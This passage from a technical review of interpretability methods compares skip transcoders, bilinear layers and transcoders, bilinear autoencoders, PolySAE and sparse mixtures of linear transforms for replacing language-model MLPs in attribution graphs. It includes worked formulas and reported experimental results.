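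Lindsey and colleagues trained several kinds of transcoders on GPT-2 and compared their replacement scores on 260 prompts. At the same sparsity, skip transcoders had lower reconstruction error than ordinary ones but generally had somewhat worse replacement scores, except when very few features were active. They think this is roughly because everything the skip path gets right lowers the reconstruction error, but the part that comes from earlier errors doesn't raise the replacement score. On Llama 3.2 1B, skip transcoders had an overall advantage over ordinary ones, though a smaller one than cross-layer transcoders had.

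They also found that better predictions don't guarantee better graphs. Extra training to match GPT-2's predictions lowered the KL divergence of a set of skip transcoders from 0.33 to 0.20. The FVU barely changed, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favorable result for Gemma 3 1B. Skip paths reduced the number of features a graph needs to account for a given share of the total influence, for both ordinary and cross-layer transcoders. This number measures how concentrated the influence is, not how much of it avoids error nodes, and the published comparison covers a single prompt. The GPT-2 result is based on far more prompts, but the Llama results suggest it may not carry over to newer models.

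### Adoption in later releases

*Gemma Scope 2* is the largest release to include skip transcoders. It covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and provides each transcoder with and without the skip path. The two smallest models also have cross-layer transcoders in both versions, where each skip matrix connects an MLP's input only to the same MLP's output. McDougall and colleagues found that the skip path lowered FVU at a given L0 in both designs. They also give a circuit-related reason for including it. If a layer merely rotates an existing feature, a linear map describes this more faithfully than a new feature would, leaving the decoder to represent what is new or nonlinear.

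Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features and building attribution graphs, hosts the skip version of at least one of these transcoders, *26-gemmascope-2-transcoder-262k* for Gemma 3 4B. EleutherAI, the nonprofit where Paulo and colleagues developed the method, has released its own skip transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B. Researchers have added skip terms to a model's own neurons after pruning and compared skip transcoders with mixtures of decoders, which choose among many full-rank matrices instead of always using the same one.

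Not everyone uses skip transcoders. The ready-made transcoders that Hanna and colleagues list for Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 are ReLU or JumpReLU, with no mention of a skip path. After their tests on GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues did not consider skip transcoders a clear improvement over ordinary ones.

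## Bilinear layers and bilinear transcoders

A skip path raises the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian but doesn't let the layer multiply two quantities. In a bilinear layer, multiplication is the only nonlinear step:

Bilinear(x) = D ( Lx ⊙ Rx )

The matrices L and R each multiply the input x, and D maps the elementwise product of Lx and Rx to the output. This is a GLU without the nonlinearity σ, with L in place of W_gate, R in place of W_up and D in place of W_down. The layer is called bilinear because its output is linear in each of Lx and Rx when the other is fixed.

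*A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) argues that this small change makes the layer much easier to analyze. The hidden activations of an ordinary MLP equal a linear map of the input, Wx, with each coordinate multiplied by a number that depends on the input. In a ReLU layer these numbers are zeros and ones, and in general one must run the layer to find them. In a bilinear layer they are the coordinates of a second linear map, Lx, so an analyst can trace them back to the input as easily as any other linear function.

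### Reading features from the weights

If l_i and r_i are the two reading directions of hidden unit i, its activation is

(l_i · x)(r_i · x) = Σ_jk L_ij R_ik x_j x_k

Every term is a fixed coefficient times a product of two input coordinates, so the activation is a quadratic form. The coefficients make up a third-order tensor, a three-dimensional array, with entries B_ijk = L_ij R_ik. Each entry measures how strongly the pair x_j and x_k drives unit i.

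An analyst usually cares about some direction u in the layer's output, such as the one that makes a particular next word more likely. If d_i is the direction unit i writes to, the output along u is

u · Bilinear(x) = xᵀ Q x, where Q = Σ_i (u · d_i) l_i r_iᵀ

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability*, call Q an interaction matrix. Since x_j x_k is the same as x_k x_j, we can average Q with its transpose without changing the output. The result is a symmetric matrix, which always has real eigenvalues λ_m and perpendicular eigenvectors v_m of length 1. In terms of these,

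u · Bilinear(x) = Σ_m λ_m (v_m · x)²

The output is now a weighted sum of squares, with no cross terms between eigenvectors. For example, if the output is the product of two coordinates p and q, then Q has eigenvalues of ½ and −½, with eigenvectors along p + q and p − q. The output is then ¼(p + q)² − ¼(p − q)², the same expression that an ordinary transcoder can only approximate with straight segments. At p = 2 and q = 3, the two terms are 6.25 and −0.25, which sum to 6.

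This calculation uses only the weights. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues give the best low-rank approximation of Q, so an analyst can start with those. But a large eigenvalue doesn't guarantee a large effect, because real inputs may rarely point along its eigenvector.

### Images and small language models

Pearce and colleagues first tried the method on networks with one bilinear layer, trained to recognize handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or clothing. They used the output direction of each class as u. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for a digit were large. The top eigenvectors for the digit 5 responded to its horizontal top stroke and its bottom curve, and one for trousers responded to the gap between the legs. Keeping a handful of eigenvectors per digit barely reduced accuracy. The top eigenvectors of separately trained networks had a cosine similarity of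 0.8 to 0.9.

The eigenvectors also showed that networks trained on images without noise relied on pixels near the edge that were almost always blank. Pearce and colleagues used the weights, without running the network, to design a pattern on those pixels that caused misclassifications.

Language models are harder to analyze because the useful output directions are not known in advance. Pearce and colleagues took these directions from SAEs for a six-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. They studied a feature that fires on negations and promotes positive words, as in "not safe". Its strongest inputs were features for negation and features for negative sentiment. Each kind had almost no effect alone, but the two together had a strong effect, as in an AND gate. The interaction matrix had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, close to the equal and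 opposite pair that a single product of two inputs gives.

They chose this circuit as a favorable example, but even here the estimate from the two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation, so it explained less than half of the variance. In a broader test that added two models of 162 and 335 million parameters trained on web text, a single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 on inputs where the feature was active. With two eigenvectors, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most features.

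These results depend on the SAE as well as the model. For one layer of the largest model, training an SAE 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its normalized reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The eigenvectors come from the weights alone, but in a deep model, data still determines which outputs to explain. Like the singular vectors of a skip matrix, the eigenvectors must be perpendicular to each other, so they can't match several overlapping concepts at once.

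### What the swap costs

Models with bilinear layers predict text slightly less well than models with the usual GLUs. In Shazeer's 2020 comparison of models with about 120 million parameters, bilinear layers matched or beat ungated MLPs and did slightly worse than SwiGLU, a common GLU whose σ is the smooth function Swish. Pearce and colleagues found a similar gap on the children's stories. After the same number of passes through the data, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU. The bilinear model trained faster, so with equal training time the gap nearly disappeared, at 1.337 and 1.336.

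Pearce and colleagues also converted an existing model, TinyLlama-1.1B, to bilinear layers. Its gates use g · sigmoid(βg) with β = 1, which becomes the linear function g/2 at β = 0. They lowered β to zero over 120 million tokens and then trained for another 280 million. The final loss was 2.217, compared with 2.168 for a copy that received the same training with β unchanged, so the converted model's perplexity was 5% higher. They expected longer training and a better schedule to narrow the gap.

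However, conversion changes weights throughout the model, and nobody has shown that the converted model still computes its answers in the same way as the original. Unlike an attribution graph with a replacement layer, the converted model also has no error nodes to record how it differs from the original.

### Fitting a quadratic to an existing MLP

Another approach keeps the model unchanged and finds the quadratic function closest to one of its MLPs. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives formulas for the linear or quadratic function with the smallest average squared error, assuming the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution or a mixture of Gaussians.

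The assumption makes it possible to calculate the necessary averages without sampling any data. To fit a linear function, for instance, we need to know how a neuron's output φ(y) varies with each input coordinate x_j, where y is the neuron's value before the nonlinearity. For Gaussian inputs, a result called Stein's lemma gives

Cov(φ(y), x_j) = Cov(y, x_j) · E[φ′(y)]

The covariance on the right comes directly from the weights and the input distribution. The other factor is the neuron's average slope, an integral over a single variable. Belrose and Rigg proved a similar reduction for quadratic and higher-degree terms, and for GLUs.

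Belrose and Rigg's quadratic approximations explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs of ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST. They measured this on artificial inputs drawn from a Gaussian mixture that imitates the digits, and left experiments on transformers to future work. Even for MNIST, the exact quadratic solution was impractical to compute. An image has 784 pixels and therefore 307,720 distinct products of two pixels, and the covariance matrix of those products has about 95 billion entries. They started from the simpler solution for independent standard Gaussian inputs and improved it by gradient descent.

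The 95% is less surprising than it sounds, because a quadratic can fit even a single ReLU well. If x follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the best quadratic approximation of ReLU(x) is about 0.2 + 0.5x + 0.2x², which explains 97% of the variance. But ReLU(x) is active on half of all inputs. For ReLU(x − 2), which is active on 2.3% of inputs, the best quadratic explains only 35% of the variance. Transcoder features are active far less often still, on about 0.02% of tokens on average, since 47 of 262,000 are active per token. A single quadratic is therefore likely to be a poor substitute for rarely active units, even though it works well for units that are often active.

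### Many quadratic pieces

A GLU avoids this problem because its gates can close. Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an x^2*, points out that a GLU with ReLU gates is piecewise quadratic. Its output is a quadratic function of the input as long as the same gates stay open, and it switches to a different quadratic when a gate opens or closes. A ReLU MLP is piecewise linear in the same sense.

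Queiruga used this to compare how fast MLPs and GLUs improve with size. For a smooth function of one variable, some choice of weights makes the root-mean-square error shrink like P⁻² for an MLP with P parameters and like P⁻³ for a GLU. Doubling the parameters then cuts the error to about a quarter in the MLP and an eighth in the GLU. When Queiruga trained both on a test function, the measured exponents were −2.18 for the MLP and −3.12 for the GLU.

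The advantage shrinks as the number of inputs grows. On a function of two variables, the exponents were −0.91 for the MLP and −1.55 for the GLU. On an airfoil dataset with five inputs, they were −0.25 and −0.39, and on a California housing price dataset with eight, both were −0.09. The derivation covers only shallow networks with one input, and Queiruga cautions that the functions inside real models may not be smooth enough to benefit. The results make it plausible that quadratic pieces are more efficient than linear ones in a replacement layer, but they don't show how large the benefit would be with thousands of inputs.

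A bilinear layer has no threshold that switches units off, so it computes the same quadratic function over its whole input space. Beyond a certain width, adding units doesn't let it represent anything new, because a sum of quadratic functions is still quadratic. It needs some form of threshold to replace an MLP in a current language model.

### A sparse bilinear layer

A bilinear transcoder would get this threshold from the same step that makes an ordinary transcoder sparse. Each feature multiplies two readings, and a function S, such as TopK or JumpReLU, sets most of the products to zero:

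z_i(x) = S( (l_i · x + a_i)(r_i · x + b_i) )

BTC(x) = Σ_i z_i(x) d_i + b_dec

The layer would have many more features than the MLP has neurons and could use the same training loss as Dunefsky and colleagues. The numbers a_i and b_i are biases. If l_i is zero and a_i is 1, the first reading is always 1 and the feature becomes an ordinary transcoder feature, so the new layer can represent everything the old one can. But each feature has three vectors instead of two, so with the same number of parameters the layer has about two-thirds as many features.

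Nobody appears to have published a wide, sparse bilinear transcoder for a language model, so the design is still a proposal. The closest example is *Pythia-410m Bilinear MLP Transcoders*, an informal release of replacement layers for all 24 MLPs of Pythia 410M, each with 4,096 hidden units and no sparsity step. The reported FVU averages 0.066 and is worst in the second and third layers, at about 0.17. These figures are hard to interpret because the release's formula and sample code don't match. The formula multiplies vectors of different lengths, while the code multiplies every unit's reading by the same number, the sum of the input coordinates. Even if the figures are right, they show only that a dense layer can be accurate. PolySAE and the bilinear autoencoders in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) also use products, but they are dictionaries that reconstruct a vector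 rather than imitate an MLP.

In theory, a bilinear transcoder recovers products exactly, because one feature with readings p and q outputs pq whenever the pair passes the threshold. The layer also avoids the parallelogram constraint, for the same reason that a GLU neuron does.

The product of two negative readings is positive, so a feature meant to fire when both readings are high, for example at 2 and 3, fires just as strongly at −2 and −3. Applying a ReLU to one reading before multiplying would prevent this and give a sparse GLU that is still bilinear whenever the feature is active.

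The rank limit remains. For a set A of active features, and leaving out the biases, the Jacobian is

J(x) = Σ_{i in A} d_i [ (r_i · x) l_i + (l_i · x) r_i ]ᵀ

The expression in brackets is a single vector, so each active feature still contributes a rank-one matrix, and the bound that Lindsey and colleagues state for ordinary transcoders still applies. But each feature can now be sensitive to any direction in the plane of l_i and r_i, depending on the input. A skip path could raise the rank, but whether it would work well with a bilinear transcoder is unknown.

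### Dividing the credit for a product

Products complicate attribution graphs. If a feature's two readings are 2 and 3, its activation is their product, 6, and it isn't clear how much of the 6 to attribute to each reading.

The usual way to assign credit is to multiply each input by the derivative of the output with respect to that input. The derivative with respect to the first reading is 3, so that reading gets 2 × 3 = 6. The second gets 3 × 2 = 6. The total is 12, twice the actual output. *MambaLRP* (2024), which deals with gated models other than transformers, calls this "spurious doubling". The error compounds, so a path through three such layers gets eight times the credit it should.

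| Method | Credit to the reading of 2 | Credit to the reading of 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Halve the gradient | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Freeze the reading of 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Freeze the reading of 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

A simple correction is to halve the gradient at every product. *RelP* (2025), a method for finding circuits in language models, uses this half rule, and so does *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), halving restores completeness, meaning that the credits add up to the output.

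The half rule can also be interpreted as an average over the two orders in which the readings can be raised from zero. Raising either one alone leaves the output at zero, and then raising the other takes it to 6, so each reading gets 3 on average. The equal split depends on starting from zero. If both readings start at 1, the output rises by 5, and the same procedure gives 2 to the first reading and 3 to the second. A nonzero starting point may be more informative when a typical input is far from zero.

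The third option is to freeze one factor, treating it as a constant. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that this assigns all the attribution to the other factor, which makes sense if the frozen factor only gates the content carried by the other. In a bilinear layer, however, swapping L and R leaves the output unchanged, so the analyst has to choose which factor to treat as the gate.

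### Edges with two sources

Each reading is itself a sum of contributions from earlier features. With attention and normalization frozen, and counting only direct paths through the residual stream, features s and t with activations z_s and z_t and decoders d_s and d_t jointly contribute

edge(s, t → i) = z_s z_t [ (l_i · d_s)(r_i · d_t) + (l_i · d_t)(r_i · d_s) ]

When s and t are the same feature, only one of the two bracketed terms counts. As in an ordinary transcoder, the bracketed part depends only on the weights, and the analyst doesn't have to freeze either reading. But the edge has two sources instead of one.

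Suppose feature A contributes 1.5 to the first reading and feature B contributes 0.5, for a total of 2. In the second reading, A contributes 1 and feature C contributes 2, for a total of 3. The activation of 6 then divides as follows:

| Pair | Contribution |
|---|---|
| A with C | 3.0 |
| A with itself | 1.5 |
| B with C | 1.0 |
| A with B | 0.5 |

The half rule divides each pair's contribution equally between its members, so A receives 3.25, C receives 2 and B receives 0.75. The total is right, but the graph no longer shows that half of the activation depends on A and C occurring together. Freezing is worse in this example. If the analyst freezes the second reading, A receives 4.5 and B 1.5, and C disappears from the graph. If the analyst freezes the first reading instead, C receives 4 and becomes the most important source, A receives 2, and B disappears.

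Showing all the pairs quickly becomes impractical. If each of 20 earlier layers has 47 active features at the same token position, there are 940 possible sources. An ordinary transcoder feature has at most 940 incoming edges from them, while a bilinear feature has up to 442,270. Calculating the contributions still takes little compute, because the analyst needs only two dot products per source and can multiply the largest ones first. In the negation circuit that Pearce and colleagues studied, a few interactions were much larger than the rest, so pruning may work well. But tracing a feature back through two bilinear layers can involve groups of up to four sources, and through three layers, up to eight.

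Earlier errors spread through products too. Suppose features supply 80% of each reading and error nodes supply the other 20%, with all contributions positive. Then 64% of the product comes from pairs of features, 32% from feature-error pairs, and 4% from pairs of errors. The half rule would still attribute 80% to features, because it gives them half of every feature-error pair. A bilinear transcoder could therefore have a smaller error of its own than an ordinary transcoder and still leave more of the activation dependent on earlier errors.

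## Quadratic features and polynomial decoders in sparse dictionaries

Two recent designs add products to sparse dictionaries. Bilinear autoencoders multiply in the encoder, so the product determines how active a feature is, while PolySAE multiplies in the decoder, where the product changes what the active features contribute to the reconstruction. Like SAEs, both reconstruct the activation vector at one point in the model, so neither is yet a replacement for an MLP.

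### Features that cover a curve

An SAE gives each feature a single direction, but some concepts seem to occupy curved or multi-dimensional sets (manifolds). Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, show that an SAE can capture a manifold either with a small group of features that together span it or with many features that each cover a small part of it.

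Suppose a concept occupies a circle of radius 1 in the plane of two perpendicular directions, v₁ and v₂. A linear feature that fires when its reading exceeds 0.9 covers an arc of about 52°, so it takes seven of them to cover the circle. A single quadratic feature is enough:

z = (v₁ · x)² + (v₂ · x)²

This equals 1 everywhere on the circle and is near zero for inputs that barely extend into the plane.

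Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, build every feature this way:

z_i = xᵀ W_i x, where W_i = Σ_j C_ij l_j r_jᵀ

As in a bilinear layer, l_j and r_j are reading directions, and C mixes their products. The simplest version, called atomic, gives each feature one product. The composite version keeps 0.1% of the entries in C, or about 16 products per feature on average. The fully quadratic version has no such limit. A circle needs a matrix W_i of rank 2, and a sphere needs rank 3.

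The eigenvectors of W_i, which can be computed without input data, show which directions the feature depends on. Pearce and colleagues used the same calculation for bilinear layers, but they first had to choose an output direction, whereas here every feature has its own matrix. In one layer of Qwen3.5 0.8B, five dimensions captured most composite features well, while the fully quadratic features used nearly all the available ones. To see a feature's shape, Dooms and colleagues project tokens onto its top three eigenvectors. One feature responds to "de" in names such as Catherine de Medici, and its tokens lie between the English "of" and unrelated uses of "de".

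But a feature that depends on several dimensions doesn't necessarily describe a curve. In the earlier paper, *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, one feature responded to words like "global" on one side and words like "believe" on the other, probably only because the two groups share a subspace. About half of the roughly 50 candidates inspected for that paper showed some nonlinear structure. Neither paper tests whether changing a position on one of these manifolds changes the model's behavior as expected.

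### Reconstructing products instead of activations

A bilinear autoencoder doesn't reconstruct x itself. Its target is X = xxᵀ, the matrix of all products of two input coordinates, and the same matrices W_i encode and decode:

X̂ = Σ_i z_i W_i

With 1,024 input dimensions, X has more than a million entries, but training never has to build it. The squared error equals

zᵀKz − 2‖z‖² + ‖x‖⁴

where K holds the similarity of every pair of features and comes directly from the weights.

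The vectors x and −x have the same products, so a bilinear autoencoder can't tell them apart. One feature's activation also doesn't identify a point on the manifold. With W scaled to unit length, the circle feature reconstructs only half of the squared length of X, and that half is the same at every point on the circle. The other half encodes the position and takes two more features to represent.

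Dooms and colleagues trained autoencoders with 8,192 features on about 8 million tokens. The fully quadratic version had the lowest error at every even-numbered layer of Qwen3.5 0.8B, followed by the composite and then the atomic version. Results for Gemma 3 1B were similar. Errors were much higher on Llama 3.2 1B, both for these autoencoders and for an ordinary TopK autoencoder, because the input had twice as many dimensions but the number of features stayed the same.

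Comparing the bilinear autoencoders with the TopK autoencoder requires a correction, because a small error in x becomes about twice as large in xxᵀ. With it, the bilinear autoencoders did better at most layers. But the TopK model had only 32 active features per token and was trained to reconstruct x. Bilinear features have no threshold, so all 8,192 can contribute, even if most contribute very little. A penalty encourages each feature to concentrate its activation on a few tokens but doesn't switch it off elsewhere. The comparison therefore doesn't show that quadratic features are more accurate at equal sparsity.

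Dooms and colleagues also prove that quadratic features are far more selective than linear ones on random inputs of length 1. At a threshold of 0.5 in 1,024 dimensions, the quadratic features fire about 10⁵⁶ times less often. However, the theorem applies the same threshold to w · x and to its square, which gives the quadratic feature a stricter condition, since (w · x)² exceeds 0.5 only when |w · x| exceeds about 0.71. If the linear feature's threshold were also 0.71, the quadratic feature would fire twice as often as the linear one, because it accepts both signs.

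Individual features are less stable than the reconstruction. Between autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty, individual features agreed by 15–50%, while the reconstructions agreed by more than 90% if the sparsity was similar. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, changing only the random seed left the reconstruction more than 99% the same. The stable reconstruction is reassuring if the aim is to find the subspace the features cover together, but circuit tracing uses individual features as nodes, so two equally good autoencoders could give different graphs.

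### PolySAE's interactions between features

*PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ordinary linear encoder and its sparsity step, but its decoder lets two features together add something to the reconstruction that neither adds alone. The paper's example is the word "Starbucks". An ordinary SAE can give the company its own feature, or it can represent the word as "star" plus "coffee", which doesn't distinguish the company from a text that happens to mention both.

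Each feature i has a vector u_i. The decoder adds these up, weighted by activation, and then takes powers of the sum coordinate by coordinate:

p = Σ_i z_i u_i

x̂ = b + C₁p + λ₂ C₂(p ⊙ p) + λ₃ C₃(p ⊙ p ⊙ p)

The numbers λ₂ and λ₃ are learned. If both are zero, this is an ordinary SAE in which feature i writes to the direction C₁u_i. The squared and cubed terms use only the first few coordinates of p, 64 of 768 for GPT-2 small. If only features i and j are active, the squared term is

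λ₂ C₂( z_i² u_i ⊙ u_i + 2 z_i z_j u_i ⊙ u_j + z_j² u_j ⊙ u_j )

The middle term is the interaction. Because of the other two terms, even a feature acting alone changes the direction it writes in as it becomes more active.

Sharing the vectors u_i keeps the decoder small. A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, and giving each pair its own output vector would take about 100 billion parameters. PolySAE adds about 690,000, or 2.7% of the ordinary SAE's 25 million. Training on GPT-2 small took 20% longer.

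Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary SAEs on the residual streams of four models, using three sparsity methods with 64 active features per token. They also tested how well a classifier could predict labels, such as a text's language or topic, from a single feature's activation. The table gives the TopK results. The last two columns show five-feature scores, calculated by adding the published improvements to the one-feature scores.

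| Model | Squared error, SAE | Squared error, PolySAE | F1, one feature, SAE | F1, one feature, PolySAE | F1, five features, SAE | F1, five features, PolySAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.52 | 0.55 | 67.1 | 77.9 | 82.3 | 84.7 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.03 | 0.04 | 71.2 | 77.0 | 81.4 | 86.8 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.23 | 0.23 | 75.9 | 81.9 | 86.1 | 88.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.59 | 1.65 | 67.7 | 68.4 | 84.6 | 77.6 |

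With the extra terms, PolySAE's error was higher than that of ordinary SAEs in seven of the twelve combinations of model and sparsity method, equal in two and lower in three. Its effect on the models' predictions was almost the same as theirs. Since PolySAE can copy any ordinary SAE, its higher error probably comes from training. On GPT-2 small, for example, requiring the columns of the matrix of u_i vectors to be perpendicular raised the classification score from 75.0 to 77.9 but also raised the error from 0.53 to 0.55.

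The classification results are better. With one feature, PolySAE scored higher in all twelve combinations, by an average of about eight points. With five features, it scored higher in eleven, by an average of 5.5 points, and trailed by seven points in the twelfth, Gemma 2 2B with TopK. Because these tests use only the encoder's activations, they suggest that a polynomial decoder helps the encoder learn cleaner features, but they don't show that the interactions themselves are meaningful.

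Evidence about the interactions is weaker. Their strength has a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the two features occur together, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of ordinary SAE features. The interactions therefore don't simply copy co-occurrence statistics, but random interaction weights would also give a correlation near zero. A language model scored 70,000 of the stronger pairs on how well they matched a combined concept, and 12% scored above 0.9. The scores were based on texts where both features fired, not on the interaction's output, and pairs of ordinary SAE features were not scored for comparison.

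Koromilas and colleagues also steered GPT-2 small by adding the directions of two features to its residual stream. Adding the directions for "Canada" and "oil" made the model complete a sentence about a controversial pipeline with "Keystone XL". PolySAE's directions did better than the ordinary SAE's for 21 of 27 concepts. However, the experiment used only the linear directions C₁u_i, so it didn't test the interaction terms either.

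### Training from MLP input to MLP output

Turning PolySAE into a transcoder would take little more than a new target. The encoder would take the MLP's input x, and the loss would compare the decoder's output with MLP(x). A bilinear autoencoder would need more changes because its decoder produces a matrix of products, which is the same for an output vector and its negative. Each feature would instead need an ordinary decoder vector d_i and a threshold to switch the feature off. The result would be a bilinear transcoder whose features can each depend on more than two input directions.

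Neither group reports training such a version, and their reconstruction results aren't evidence of how well it would work. An autoencoder reconstructs its own input, so it never has to compute a product that is missing from the input. A gated MLP does compute products, so product terms could reduce the error when replacing one, even though they didn't reduce it in PolySAE.

The sparsity step may be harder to transfer. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* reports that TopK needed more than 500 active features to match the paper's other versions. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) uses a different kind of product. A feature fires only when two readings are both positive, and its activation is the square root of their product. With 8 to 64 active features, this autoencoder was about as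 accurate as an ordinary TopK SAE. The readings are shared among features and were much harder to interpret than the features, so an analyst could label a feature without understanding what makes it fire.

A product in the encoder changes when a feature fires, so a single feature can detect a circle, or digits that add up to 5, while still writing to one fixed direction. With a product in the decoder, as in PolySAE, a feature still fires when a linear function of the input x exceeds a threshold. PolySAE therefore can't have a single feature for digits that add up to 5, although several features together could produce the right output. But it can reuse the feature for "star" in many combinations, whereas an encoder-side design needs a separate feature for each product. A product in the decoder also doesn't raise the limit on the Jacobian's rank, because the output still depends on x only through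 the active features.

### Linear edges with changing weights

In a transcoder's edges, the dot product d_s · e_t is the same on every prompt. With a quadratic feature t, an analyst can keep one edge per source by freezing one copy of x:

edge(s → t) = z_s × d_s · (W_t x)

Here W_t is symmetric, and attention and normalization are frozen as before. These edges add up to t's activation before the threshold, but W_t x, which changes with the input, replaces the fixed encoder e_t. Suppose t is the circle feature, A writes (3, 0) in its plane, and B writes (−1, 4). Their sum is (2, 4), so t's value is 20, with 6 from A's edge and 14 from B's. Without B, A's edge would be 9, even though A's activation and weights would be the same.

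With PolySAE as a transcoder, the encoder e_t stays fixed and the decoder changes:

edge(s → t) = z_s × e_t · [ C₁u_s + λ₂ C₂(u_s ⊙ p) + λ₃ C₃(u_s ⊙ p ⊙ p) ]

If the analyst freezes p, these edges add up to everything the layer contributes to t, apart from its constant term. Suppose s has activation 3 and its linear direction has a dot product of 0.4 with e_t, so the edge is 1.2. If another active feature changes the expression in brackets so that the dot product rises to 0.6, the edge becomes 1.8.

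A graph needs edges with several sources to show the combinations themselves. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) already adds feature interactions to attribution graphs to explain attention patterns. The encoder-side design lets any two features that write to the residual stream interact, even if they are in different layers, while the decoder-side design only lets features interact if they are in the same layer and at the same token position. The table starts from the count of incoming edges for a bilinear transcoder, with 20 earlier layers and 47 active features in each, and extends it to products in the decoder.

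| Design | Single sources | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transcoder | 940 | 0 | 0 |
| Product in the encoder | 0 | 442,270 | 0 |
| Product in the decoder, squared term only | 940 | 22,560 | 0 |
| Product in the decoder, squared and cubed terms | 940 | 22,560 | 368,480 |

Without the cubed term, the decoder-side graph is about 20 times smaller than the encoder-side one. Earlier errors are also simpler to handle in it, because each error adds a separate term to the input of a feature with a linear encoder.

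## MOLT: sparse mixtures of low-rank linear transforms

Multiplying features together still limits each active feature to adding at most one to the rank of the layer's Jacobian. A sparse mixture of linear transforms (MOLT) removes this limit by replacing transcoder features, which each write to one fixed direction, with transforms that each apply a whole matrix to the input. A gate determines whether, and how strongly, each matrix acts on a given token. Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed the design in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (2025), and they describe the work as preliminary and many of its results as incomplete.

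### Lookup tables for addition

The motivation for MOLT came from arithmetic. When Anthropic researchers traced addition with transcoders, they found features for very specific sums, such as adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 to get one that ends in 5. There are 100 ordered pairs of last digits, so covering every pair this way needs up to 100 features for the last digit alone.

Such a table gives correct answers but hides any rule the model may well be using to produce them. In their review of circuit tracing, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues cite evidence from Kantamneni and colleagues that transformers arrange numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs for the same task don't seem to recover the helix. The review attributes this to the training objective, which encourages a transcoder to preserve information but not geometry. Graphs built from lookup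 features can show how a model computed 57 + 39, but not how it adds numbers in general.

Lindsey and colleagues also object that capturing all of a model's computation in such small pieces would probably take an astronomical number of features, with many more parameters than the model itself. They connect the problem to feature splitting, where several narrow features replace a general one, and to absorption, where a specific feature takes over some of a general feature's cases, so the general feature misses them. Shi and colleagues describe a related result from a language model with about 67 million parameters, where the number of transcoder features in use kept rising as the dictionary grew.

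Transcoders don't always break addition up this way. Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one MLP that respond periodically to numbers. In three public transcoders for that model, Shabalin and Piotrowski found features that closely match those neurons. Removing the features' contributions cut the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. These ordinary transcoders therefore preserved at least some of the periodic structure.

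### A sum of gated matrices

A MOLT computes

f(x) = Σ_t φ(e_t · x − b_t) U_t V_t x

The gate of transform t depends on the input's component along the direction e_t and has threshold b_t. The layer's nonlinearity φ returns zero for most transforms on any given token. V_t compresses the input to r_t numbers, and U_t expands them to the full width of the residual stream, so U_t V_t has rank at most r_t.

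Training compares f(x) with the MLP's true output, as for a transcoder, and adds a sparsity penalty. In its L1 form, the penalty is

λ Σ_t φ(e_t · x − b_t) ‖U_t V_t‖_F

The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Without this factor, training could reduce the penalty tenfold by making every gate ten times smaller and every matrix ten times larger, with no change in the layer's output.

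The norm also makes the L1 penalty favor a few large transforms over many small ones that would do the same job. A matrix that passes r perpendicular directions through at their original length has a norm of √r. With gates of 1, one rank-512 transform of this kind adds 22.6 to the penalty, while sixteen rank-32 transforms that cover the same 512 directions add 5.7 each, or about 90 in total.

Addition shows why a matrix can be a better unit than a feature. Suppose the model places the last digits on a circle, 36° apart, with 6 at 216°. Adding 9 is a rotation by 324°, which moves 6 to 540°, the same angle as 180°, the position of 5. The same rotation adds 9 to any other digit, so ten rank-2 transforms cover all 100 pairs if each transform's gate opens for a different value of the second digit.

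Four transforms would also be enough. A rotation by an angle β equals cos β · I + sin β · Q, where I is the identity matrix and Q is a quarter turn. Four ReLU gates can supply the positive and negative parts of cos β and sin β, with at most two open at once. But this solution opens more gates on most digits, and its L1 penalty is about 26% higher on average, so training for sparsity would favor the ten transforms. The ten are also easier to label because each adds a particular digit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned rotation to explain how a MOLT could represent modular addition, but as an illustration, not an experimental result.

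### Neurons that share a gate

A rank-1 transform with a ReLU gate computes ReLU(e · x − b)(v · x) u, which is a GLU neuron with ReLU in place of the smooth threshold. A rank-32 transform is equivalent to 32 such neurons with the same gate reading but different up readings and output directions. A MOLT can therefore recover the products that a GLU computes, and it does so efficiently if the MLP's neurons switch on and off in groups.

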